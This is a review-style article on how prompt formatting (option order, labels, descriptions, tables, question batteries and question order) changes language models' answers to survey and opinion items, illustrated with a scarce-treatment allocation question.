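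For the instruction-tuned models, removing the labels made answers more consistent when the options were in random order. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts in linking symbols to options. In a shuffled scale, for example, "1" might stand for "somewhat disagree" and "2" for "strongly agree", so the numbers no longer follow the order of the answers. However, removing the labels would also change the reply format, because the treatment prompt could no longer ask for one letter and the model would have to write "Need" or "Expected benefit" instead.

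### First, last or next to last

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found a bias towards the end of the list. They gave nine instruction-tuned models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and collected more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine models chose an option more often when reversing the list moved it from first place to last. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was more than 2,000 percent. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so the model must have chosen that option less than 5 percent of the time when it came first. The increase could have been from 1 percent to just over 21 percent, for example, or from 4 percent to just over 84 percent.

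Position alone may not have caused the change. In the paper's example, each option keeps its number, so the reversed list begins with "don't know", labelled −1, and ends with "very important", labelled 1. But *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for running such surveys, describes a reversal that renumbers the options, so that "very important" goes from 1 to 5. Under that procedure, a model might be favouring the higher number. Kreutner and colleagues also report that 69 percent of responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro were fully robust to reversal, compared with 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

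Other models have the opposite bias. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 reliably favoured earlier options across ten test conditions, but the effect was five times as large in some conditions as in others. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract the same amount from every question.

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Each item has a five-point scale of support between two opposing positions. Neither position naturally comes first, so Nikolaev presented them in both orders. Larger models tended to weakly favour whichever statement came second, so they switched sides when the order changed.

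Suppose 1 means strong support for the first statement and 5 means strong support for the second. If a model answers 4 in both orders, its second answer becomes a 2 when converted to the original order. The average is 3, which is neutral, although Nikolaev found that models rarely declared themselves neutral. The model might be favouring whichever statement comes second, or it might be favouring the fourth step of the scale, which is the next-to-last option if the scale is printed from 1 to 5. Telling these apart would require reversing the scale as well as the statements.

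### Order effects in current models

Order effects are often small in recent models, but not always. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked six models to judge the same items 33 times each, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. In 83 percent of model-item pairs, all 33 answers were the same, and the advantage of coming first was 2.1 points on average. But order effects reached 23.3 points in GPT-5 mini on yes/no questions. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), where models assigned texts to ordered categories, reversing the order of the labels changed about one in twelve of GPT-5.4's answers. The test ran at temperature 0, which rules out sampling noise.

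The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. When a question such as "Do you approve?" lists "yes" first, a bias toward affirmative answers, the word "yes" or the first option would favor the same response. Huang separated these biases by changing whether the question asked about approval or opposition, reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias.

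With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias of −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. Both Gemini models favoured the first option on the same test, but changing the labels could reverse the direction of a model's bias. More reasoning reduced some biases but not others. At the maximum reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6's position bias shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, while its bias towards a particular answer word persisted.

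Huang also found that these biases were largest when a model was close to undecided, and that changing the order or the answer word made little difference when it strongly favoured one action. A small average order effect may therefore mean only that the researcher chose dilemmas on which the model had a clear preference. A model with no firm preference between need and expected benefit could be far more sensitive to their order than its results on easier questions suggest.

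Swapping the order of the options can't remove every bias in a model's answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes/no comparison, but with neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. Averaging over orders and labels doesn't remove this bias, because one answer is still affirmative in every version. Huang could cancel it only by also reversing what the question asked.

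## Adding a description to each option

A researcher who wants to describe "expected benefit" first has to decide how to count it. Years of life and lives saved are both reasonable measures, and each leads to a different description of option B:

```
B. Expected benefit: The patient expected to gain the most years of life gets the treatment.

B. Expected benefit: The patient whose chance of survival would rise most gets the treatment.
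```

Under the second description, each treatment goes to the patient whose chance of survival would rise most, which saves the most lives on average. For example, a treatment might raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival from 50 to 70 percent and a 70-year-old's from 20 to 70 percent. If they survive, the younger patient will live another 40 years and the older one another 10.

| | 30-year-old | 70-year-old |
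|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected years of life gained | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Option B favours the older patient when it means saving lives and the younger patient when it means gaining years. A model that objects to rules favouring the young could choose B in the first case and reject it in the second without contradicting itself.

People usually add a description to settle an ambiguity like this. But a description can also narrow or broaden the position, include praise or criticism of it, give a reason for it, or just make one option longer than the others.

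### Supplying a missing meaning

In an experiment from December 2022, a model probably misread a question in a way that option descriptions prevent. For *What does AI believe in?*, a researcher gave four early OpenAI models 30 questions from the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. One question asks whether zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean a being physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. When the researcher asked which answer was most persuasive, text-davinci-003, the strongest of the four models, chose "metaphysically possible", which is a sensible answer if the question is about the zombies in horror films. When the researcher added the word "Philosophical" to the question, the model chose "inconceivable".

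The researcher concluded that the model had misinterpreted "zombies". That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the paper gives only one answer per model and wording, so sampling noise could explain the change. When the researcher asked which answer was more rationally justified, text-davinci-003 chose "inconceivable" with or without the extra word. The clarification also didn't bring the model's answer closer to the philosophers' most popular one, "conceivable but not metaphysically possible". A model can interpret a question correctly and still give a different answer from people, so agreement with them is a poor test of whether a clarification has worked.

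The options can also clarify a question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol rewording a survey question whose opening text was incomplete. Given only that text, the model misunderstood the question and wrote five versions that didn't fit the original options. When the researchers included the options, all five versions kept the intended meaning. A plain prompt may therefore need less explanation than its question alone suggests.

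Tasks with an answer key show how much descriptions can improve accuracy when the option names are uninformative. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one test, a model called Jev had to choose the right tool for a user's request. It was right 2.3 percent of the time when the tool names were meaningless codes, and 84.4 percent of the time when a one-line definition followed each code. Bodner points out that accuracy without definitions was bound to be close to zero, because the codes gave no information about the tools. The result shows that Jev can use a definition when it has no other information about an option.

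Descriptions made less difference when the names already meant something:

| Option names | Change in Jev's accuracy with descriptions |
|---|---|
| Invented tool names, such as "Mossgate Queue" | +25.0 points |
| Tool names from a public catalogue | +8.4 points |
| Clear names for types of user request | −1.0 points |
| Clear names for types of legal clause | −0.4 points |

The figure for the public catalogue may be too high, because its creators generated the test requests from the tool descriptions.

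"Expected benefit" falls between these cases. The words are familiar, so a model can give them some meaning, but people could reasonably disagree about which meaning is right. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) left out definitions that experts dispute, such as those of "fluency", reasoning that these would make it hard to separate a model's sensitivity to definitions from real disagreement about a concept. That made sense for their study, but disputed definitions are the ones that matter most in opinion research.

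### When the label outweighs the description

Adding a description doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave four models correct definitions of the labels in classification tasks, then swapped the definitions between labels. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When GPT-4 sorted posts about mental health, swapping the definitions cut its score from 0.35 to an average of 0.17. When it judged whether one sentence followed from another, the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. The researchers conclude that models often rely on their existing understanding of a label, especially in general tasks.

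Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether models follow an option's familiar name or its definition. In one version of a question, "yes" meant that a person should inspect a case and "no" meant that nobody needed to. The other version swapped the definitions. A model that followed the definitions would switch words and keep the same decision. Laya, a small open-weight decision model, changed its decision on 76.9 percent of 1,200 questions, mostly because it kept the same word. When the options were named 0 and 1 instead, it changed its decision on only 6.5 percent. The figures for Jev were 32.5 and 2.1 percent.

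Few survey designers would define "yes" as "no", but labels can also dominate when they agree with their definitions. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested a version of Laya on three classification tasks:

| What the options contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Meaningful labels and definitions | 84.9% |
| Meaningful labels only | 85.6% |
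| Letters and definitions | 79.7% |
| Letters only | 56.9% |

The definitions raised the model's accuracy by about 23 points when the labels were letters, so the model could clearly use them. But they did not improve accuracy when the labels were meaningful.

Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to how the software writes the options. Laya receives each option as a label, a colon and a definition, while a similar model called VON receives only the definition. Changing the labels no longer affected Laya's answers once the researchers removed them from its input, and VON became sensitive to labels when they were added to its input. The researchers also found that labels could interfere with definitions in ordinary language models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

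The described treatment question uses the same arrangement as Laya's input. If a model gives the same answer whether benefit means years or lives, it may think the difference is unimportant, or it may be responding to the words "expected benefit" and giving little weight to the rest. A researcher can investigate by removing the names:

```
A. The sickest patient gets the treatment.
B. The patient expected to gain the most years of life gets the treatment.
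C. Every patient has the same chance of getting the treatment.
```

If replacing years with lives now changes the answer, the name probably kept that difference from affecting the answer before. This version is useful as a check, but it shouldn't automatically replace the original, because names can carry information that the descriptions leave out. On questions with three or more options, Sun and colleagues found that replacing the names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4 to 27.8 percent, with the definitions unchanged. Laya is a small classifier, though, and a large chat model may give more weight to descriptions.

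### Changing the position

A description can change what someone has to believe to choose an option, because it can define a familiar word more narrowly than people normally use it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) classifies advice using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, one of which is hedonism. The paper defines hedonism as covering pleasure and enjoyment, but excludes comfort, balance and stress reduction unless enjoyment is the main goal. Advice to spend a quiet evening at home might count as hedonism in the everyday sense but not under this definition. The researchers revised their definitions after comparing the model's classifications with people's, which makes sense when the aim is to classify text consistently. In an opinion survey, narrowing an option this way would change who could agree with it.

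Here are a narrower and a broader version of expected benefit, both measured in years of life:

```
B. Expected benefit: The patient who would gain the most years always gets the treatment.

B. Expected benefit: Patients who would gain more years get some priority.
```

Someone who thinks life expectancy should be one factor but not the only one could reject the first and accept the second. If a model does the same, its answers are consistent.

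Adding a concrete case can also change the item. "A 30-year-old gets the treatment before a 70-year-old" follows from the life-years rule in the example, but it requires a judgement about two people rather than about a principle. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared the priorities that ten models expressed in response to general statements with those they expressed in concrete conflicts between values. On average across Schwartz's ten values, 7.8 models shifted in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 if each model had shifted at random. All ten models moved the same way on tradition and benevolence. The study shows that models' answers about principles are an unreliable guide to their answers about cases. But it changed far more than the descriptions of the options, so it can't show how large an effect a description would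 have.

A description improves the measurement if it specifies the meaning the researcher intended. If it changes the position, the plain and described versions are different items, and any difference in the answers is a difference between those items. The same description can do either, depending on the survey's purpose. The life-years description makes the question more accurate for a hospital considering whether to rank patients by years of life gained, but it is too narrow for a researcher who wants to measure support for maximising benefit in general.

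### Praise, reasons and length

Two descriptions can specify the same rule and still differ in how attractive they make it sound:

```
B. Expected benefit: The treatment does the most good by adding the most years of life.

B. Expected benefit: Older patients lose out to those who would gain more years of life.
```

The closest evidence on approving words comes from Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*. They asked three decision models to choose the funnier of two short texts, the more helpful of two replies or the better of two summaries. They placed notes above the texts, labelling one as preferred by 80 percent of previous readers and the other as preferred by 20 percent, and then swapped the notes. They had told the models to judge only the texts, but all three models favoured the text labelled 80 percent in all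 three tasks. Swapping the notes changed Perplexity Decider's choice in 40.4 percent of the humour pairs, while repeating an identical request changed it in 0.08 percent.

A claim that most readers prefer a text is probably stronger than an approving phrase such as "does the most good". It is also arguably relevant to humour, since the text most readers prefer may well be funnier. The experiment therefore shows that favourable information attached to an option can sway a model, but it gives little idea of how much a few approving words would matter in a question about medical ethics.

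A description that includes a reason can persuade the model to choose that option. If option B ends with "because young patients have more life to lose" and the other options have no reasons, the model has an argument for only one side. Choosing B might be a reasonable response to that argument, but the survey would then be measuring how persuasive the argument is as well as what the model would have answered without it. Even an assertion with no argument can have a large effect. In one of Bodner's tests, Jev had to send customers' messages to the right team, and adding one line that claimed a wrong team was correct cut its accuracy from 87 to 33 percent. That line was in the message, not in an option, so the test is only indirect evidence about descriptions.

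Length alone may also matter. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, used GPT-4o to lengthen the options in a multiple-choice knowledge test, with an instruction not to hint at the answer. They then tested models with either the correct option or one wrong option in its longer form:

| Model | Original | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
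| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

All three models tended to choose the longer option, and the smallest model did so most. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also varied how much text they added. Its score rose from 65.5 percent to 70.0 percent when the correct option had fewer than 10 tokens, and to 84.0 percent when it had more than 20. Lengthening a wrong option lowered the score by at most five points, with no steady trend. Perhaps extra text has more influence when it supports an answer the model already favours.

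The test doesn't completely separate length from content. In the paper's example, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", which is more flattering as well as longer. When people checked 100 of the rewritten questions, they found that the meaning had changed in only one, but a model might respond to differences that people consider harmless. The effect of length could also be larger on opinion questions. Huang found that biases from order and wording were strongest when a model was close to undecided, and the same may be true here.

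Descriptions can also differ in how specific they are. Azizi and colleagues built a test in which one option stated a detailed rule for handling customer requests and the other said only "none of the above applies". At first, the models' answers seemed to depend on which letter labeled the detailed rule. After the researchers gave both options definitions of similar length and detail, the effect disappeared for two of the three versions of Laya. The researchers concluded they had been measuring a preference for the more specific definition.

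The treatment question has a similar imbalance. The description of need is six words long, while the life-years description is 13. If a model favours expected benefit more when the descriptions are added, it may be responding to the extra words.

### Checking what a description has changed

There is little direct evidence on how descriptions affect models' opinions. Even research on values mostly concerns other tasks. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) asks models to identify the Schwartz value expressed in a text and gives them only the values' names, whereas *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* uses detailed definitions for a similar task. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what effect the definitions had, and neither task asks for the model's own preference. A researcher who adds descriptions to an opinion survey therefore has to test their effects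 directly.

Researchers can check whether a description changes an option's meaning by asking people what the options mean, without telling them how the models answered or what result is expected. Showing people the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old and asking which patient each version of option B favours would be more informative than asking whether the versions are "equivalent", which is rather vague. Suppose 20 people see the plain label, and 11 name the younger patient while nine name the older one. If all 20 name the younger patient after seeing the life-years description, the description has settled a real ambiguity. If 19 had originally named the older patient, it would have reversed the usual meaning.

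The same people could rate how attractive each option sounds, which would help catch loaded wording. But their ratings can't show how a model interprets the label. For example, a model might misinterpret "zombies", which a group of philosophers would not find ambiguous.

To measure the effect of the extra text, the researcher can replace each description with neutral text of the same length. Option B might become "Expected benefit: This is one of the rules that a hospital could decide to use". If P, N and D are the shares choosing B with the plain, neutral and described options, then

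D − P = (N − P) + (D − N).

Suppose a model chooses an option 30 percent of the time with no description, 38 percent with filler text of the same length as the description, and 45 percent with the description itself. Eight points of the 15-point increase come from adding text of that length, and the other seven come from what the description says. Those seven points could still include the effects of praise for the option or a reason to choose it, so the comparison doesn't show that the description only clarified the option.

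Even neutral text can change a model's answers. In Agrawal and Mamidi's study, adding notes that did not specify the source of each summary lowered the probability Jev gave to one of the two summaries by an average of 4.7 points. Bodner found that polite phrases and assigned personas barely changed Jev's accuracy compared with a plain request. Compared with a neutral opening of the same length, they raised it by about one point, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Testing several neutral texts would show whether the result depends on which one the researcher chose.

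The researcher should also test rival descriptions of the same option, matched as closely as possible in length, tone and detail. If 45 percent of answers favour expected benefit when it is defined as years of life and 44 percent when it is defined as lives saved, the choice of definition has little effect on the result, provided the model isn't responding to the label and ignoring the descriptions. If the figures are 50 and 25 percent, the researcher should report both rather than their average, which would not measure support for either rule.

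## Putting the question in a table

To a model, the treatment table is one continuous string of characters. With the line breaks written as \n, it begins like this:

```
| Option | Description |\n|---|---|\n| A. Need | The sickest patient gets the treatment. |\n| B. Expected benefit | The patient whose health
```

The first line is the header row. The hyphens in the second line mark it as a header for display software and add nothing about the treatment. The string has no vertical layout, so "Description" is connected to "The sickest patient gets the treatment" only because each follows the second bar in its line. To connect them, a model needs to have learned that convention from other tables.

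No published study appears to give models the same opinion items as plain questions, with option descriptions and in a table. *Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025) presents questionnaire data in six layouts, including Markdown, but its tasks, such as counting respondents, have right answers. Kamal and colleagues used opinion items and found that layout changes affected answers to them more than answers to factual items, but they don't list tables among their changes. The case that a table can change a model's opinions therefore rests on tests of other layouts and other tasks.

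### Layout when there is a right answer

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only small formatting details, such as capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options and the punctuation between a field's name and its content. Some formats separated fields with double bars, as in "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", but none had rows and columns. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

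The differences between formats were big enough to change which model looked better. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would win by at least two points in another format. In 76 percent of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who used only one format could have been confident in the wrong general conclusion.

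He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, rewrote whole prompts as plain text, Markdown, or the data formats JSON or YAML, but not as tables. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7 percent with JSON and 50.0 percent with Markdown. A version of GPT-4 did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2 percent against 73.9 percent with JSON.

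He and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses in Markdown and JSON to only 16 percent of the questions. That is surprisingly low, because even if success in the two formats were unrelated, the model would be right in both on about 30 percent of the questions (0.597 × 0.500). The comparison may have counted some differently worded versions of the same answer as different.

These models are now old, but Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, found similar instability in current ones, and they did test markdown tables. They used four decision models, including Jev, and three ordinary language models. One task was to classify a record from its data. A blood donor's record, for example, was originally a list of bare numbers, with the names of the fields given earlier in the prompt. The table put the names and numbers together:

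```
[21.0, 3.0, 750.0, 70.0]

| Recency | Frequency | Monetary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.0 | 3.0 | 750.0 | 70.0 |
```

The researchers counted how many decisions changed, and compared that with the number that changed when they sent the identical request again. The scores below are out of 100 and give each class equal weight:

| Model | Changed on repeating the request | Changed with the table | Original score | Score with the table |
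|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7% | 12.8% | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Clef | 1.6% | 11.8% | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6% | 14.0% | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 18.3% | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 17.4% | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 12.4% | 52.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 15.6% | 44.0 | 44.8 |

GPT-6 Luna ran at temperature 1, so much of its 17.4 percent is probably sampling noise. For the other six models, the table changed far more decisions than repetition did, yet no score rose by more than about four points. A score can stay nearly the same even when many decisions change, because new errors offset new correct answers. If a table changes 140 of 1,000 decisions, correcting 72 and making 68 wrong, accuracy rises by only 0.4 points.

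For six of the seven models, the table changed fewer decisions than writing the record as a list, as sentences or as JSON. All four layouts put each name closer to its number than the original did, and the original was the weakest format for most models. Some decisions may therefore have changed because the data was easier to read, which would matter less for an opinion question whose options are already in words.

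Most of the decisions that changed were close. Among the quarter of records on which a decision model was most confident, only 0.9 to 3.1 percent changed under any rewrite of the table, compared with about a third of all records. This fits Huang's results on moral dilemmas, so a table would probably also most affect opinion items where the model has no firm preference.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, compared plain text, prose, Markdown with headings and bullets, and a markdown table, using the same content in each. In one experiment, five models had to recall facts about fictional places, guilds and creatures. All of them were right at least 98 percent of the time in every layout until the text was longer than about 64,000 tokens. With longer texts, the best layout varied:

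| Model and approximate length | Plain text | Prose | Markdown | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 tokens | 38.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 85.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 86.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |

The treatment table is only a few dozen words long, so a current model is unlikely to have trouble finding an option's description. If the table changes the model's answer, it is more likely because the layout affects a close decision.

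Layout can also make a model fail at the task altogether. In Eliav's other experiment, the models had to write an essay that followed up to 160 rules. With 80 rules, the share that Gemini Flash followed was 15 percentage points lower when the rules were in a table than when they were in plain text. For the other four models, the difference was at most 2.5 points. Many of Gemini's failed replies contained no essay, only what looked like part of its internal check of the rules. If a survey recorded such replies as refusals, Gemini would seem unusually reluctant to answer, even though the table caused the problem.

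Tables may also make arithmetic harder, though the evidence is weak. *Beyond Words* (2025) gave models management problems in direct, narrative and tabular form. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.305 for tables and about 0.225 for the other two forms, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

### What a table might do to an opinion question

In a two-column table, each description still comes immediately after the option's name, so the distance between them hardly changes. Turning the table on its side changes it much more:

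```
| | A. Need | B. Expected benefit | C. Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the treatment | The sickest patient | The patient whose health would improve most | Every patient has the same chance |
```

The names of options B and C now come between "A. Need" and its description. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar rearrangement on a task where models checked claims against a table. Swapping the table's rows and columns spread the facts about each record across several lines, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 8.1 points for all seven models. Writing the table in Markdown without swapping them changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points in either direction. The effect of this rearrangement on opinions is untested.

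A table with more columns invites a side-by-side comparison of the options:

```
| Option | Puts the sickest first | Aims to save the most years | Gives equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Need | Yes | No | No |
| B. Expected benefit | No | Yes | No |
| C. Lottery | No | No | Yes |
```

Each option has one "Yes". Without the last column, the lottery would have only "No" and would look like the worst choice, although the lottery itself would be the same. Each column heading is a criterion for comparing the options, so adding or removing one changes the content of the question as well as its layout. It seems plausible that a model would give more weight to the criteria in the headings, but there is no direct test of this on opinion items.

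Evidence suggests that models use headings when they classify data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the field names from the records, between 23 and 41 percent of decisions changed, depending on the model, and every score fell by at least five points. Attaching the names to the wrong values also changed many decisions. But a neutral heading like "Description" probably matters much less than one that names a criterion, because "The sickest patient gets the treatment" is clear without a heading, while a number like 21.0 means little without one.

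Changing the criterion in a question can change the answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports a test in which a model chose between two business models. Asking which was "more likely to succeed" and which was "a better idea" gave almost the same results, but asking which was "better written" shifted them by 12 to 13 points. This shift is reasonable because the last wording is a different question. A table heading such as "Years of life gained" might also change the question, and so the answer, without the researcher noticing.

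When a table has several columns, their order needs testing too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, shuffling or reversing the columns changed between 15 and 23 percent of the record classifications. Testing only the order of the options, which are in rows here, would miss this effect.

A table might also suggest what kind of document the text comes from. Tables are common in reports and forms, so a model might continue the treatment question like a policy document rather than like a person giving advice. This is conjecture. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* provides the closest evidence, but its formal prompts changed too many other things at once to isolate the effect of layout.

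Telling a model what role to answer in can have a very large effect. In the business test, asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the company's founder shifted its choices by 85 points. Table formatting is a much weaker cue, if it suggests a role at all.

Finally, a researcher could ask for the answer inside the table, by ending the prompt with an unfinished row:

```
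| Your choice |
```

The next token might then be a letter, an option's name or a word copied from another cell, such as "Yes". Checking the first token only for A, B and C could miss many of these replies. It's also unclear whether a table cell would narrow the answers as JSON did in Parikh's study. Keeping the answer instruction outside the table, as the original tabular prompt does, avoids the problem.

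### Several items in one table

A table can also hold several items, one in each row:

```
| Statement | Agreement, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The sickest patient should get a scarce treatment. | |
| The patient whose health would improve most should get it. | |
| Every patient should have the same chance of getting it. | |
```

An ordinary language model completes this table from top to bottom. When it rates the lottery, its ratings of need and expected benefit are already in the text and can affect its answer. For instance, a model that has just given need a 5 might rate the lottery lower to stay consistent. The later statements can also affect the first rating, because they're already in the prompt. A table of options for one item has neither problem, since it asks for only one answer.

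Survey researchers call a group of items presented together a battery. Kreutner and colleagues compare a battery with two other ways of presenting a questionnaire. In single-item mode, each question starts a new conversation. In sequential mode, the questions come one at a time in the same conversation, so the model has the earlier questions and answers but not the later ones. In battery mode, all the questions are in one prompt, though not necessarily in a table, and the model answers them in one reply.

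They had ten models play 7,530 participants in an American election survey, who had rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. With 16 questions, three modes and three repetitions, this produced 10.8 million answers. The researchers compared the distribution of the models' ratings with that of the real participants, within groups defined by gender, race and ideology. Lower figures mean a closer match:

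| Model | Single-item | Sequential | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.68 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |

The battery matched the real distributions better than single items did for eight of the ten models. It made much less difference to predictions for individuals. Llama 3.3 70B's average error was 17.67 points with the battery and 17.87 with single items. The battery was also the fastest format for that model, taking about an hour and a half for a full run, compared with nearly three and a half hours for single items and nine and a half for sequential questions. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for long descriptions of participants, provided researchers check that it works for their model and task.

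Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, also found that grouping questions usually helped models predict people's answers, improving accuracy in 46 of 48 comparisons across four surveys and four models. Accuracy was lower when the researchers grouped questions at random or put them in a random order, and very large groups brought no further improvement. Grouped prompts also gave the model more of the person's real answers to use for each question, so the gains don't all come from using one answer to predict the next.

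The same links between answers can be a problem when researchers want to measure a model's own opinions. A person's view of religion may help a model predict that person's view of same-sex marriage. But if a model's rating of need changes its rating of the lottery, the second rating no longer shows how the model would rate the lottery alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends checking for this spillover by asking for ratings both separately and together, and by changing the order of the criteria.

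Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing how models judge many rows in one table. In one task, models looked for unusual records in batches of 15. For six of the seven models, putting the batch in one markdown table changed more decisions than using lists, sentences or JSON. With Llama 3.3 70B, the table changed 17.8 percent of decisions, and the other layouts changed between 7.9 and 11.2 percent. Shuffling the records within a batch while keeping the original format changed between 7 and 25 percent of decisions, depending on the model.

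Another of their tests suggests that questions can affect each other even without earlier answers in the text. The decision models classified 16 records in one request, returning probabilities for all of them without writing anything. For three of the models, shuffling the 16 questions changed the results barely more than repeating the same request did. For Clef, shuffling changed 14.9 percent of decisions, while repeating the request changed 1.6 percent.

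### The order of the questions

People's answers also depend on which question comes first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Fifty percent of respondents said Clinton was when the poll asked about him first, and 57 percent said so when it asked about him second. For Gore, the figure was 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second.

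Kang tested 18 pairs of questions, including pairs from historical surveys, on Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model. For each pair, Kang put every possible first answer into the conversation in turn, rather than using only the one the model happened to give. Kang then measured the probabilities of the answers to the second question and weighted them by how likely each first answer was.

For example, suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of agreeing that the sickest patient should go first. If it agrees, it then has a 10 percent chance of supporting a lottery, and if it disagrees, a 60 percent chance. Its overall support for the lottery is

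0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent.

If the model supports the lottery 35 percent of the time when asked about it first, but 20 percent of the time when asked about need beforehand, the earlier question has lowered its support by 15 points.

For 14 of the 18 pairs, the two shifts added up to at least 31 points, about twice the total in the Clinton–Gore poll. For the other four, the total was under three points. For 17 of the pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99 percent in most of the measurements. When a model this close to 100 percent changes its answer, its result can jump by nearly 100 points, while the average of many people's answers usually moves less. The large effects therefore don't necessarily mean that the model was more easily influenced than people are.

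Kang also checked whether Qwen's answers followed the QQ equality, a regularity found in human surveys. Under this equality, the chance of getting one "yes" and one "no" is the same whichever question comes first, even if the share of "yes" answers to each question changes. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the chance was 22.1 percent in one order and 22.5 percent in the other. Earlier research had found that the equality approximately held in 72 datasets. Qwen's answers departed from it by more than two percentage points on 13 of the 18 pairs. Kang warns against drawing conclusions about how the model forms its answers, because the model's probabilities were so close to 0 or 100 percent.

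The option labels also affected the results. Thirteen of the pairs used A and B as labels, and Kang ran them with the labels both ways round. Swapping the labels changed whether the QQ equality held for four pairs. In one of these, the two order shifts added up to 146 points with the first labelling and only three with the second. A researcher who used only the second labelling would have concluded that question order hardly mattered for that pair.

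## How far answers move, by question and by model

Results from studies of prompt format are hard to compare because some report changed decisions, while others report percentage-point shifts or lost accuracy. For opinions, a researcher can measure consistency, which is how often a model gives its most common answer, or the distance between two distributions of answers.

Suppose a model answers the treatment question in ten formats and picks need in seven, expected benefit in two and the lottery in one. Then

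consistency = 7 / 10 = 0.7.

With three options and ten formats, the model must pick some option at least four times, so the lowest possible consistency score is 0.4, and random picks would average about 0.5. With only two formats, the lowest score is 0.5 and random picks would average 0.67. An average score of 0.7 over many items is therefore barely above chance with two formats per item but well above it with ten.

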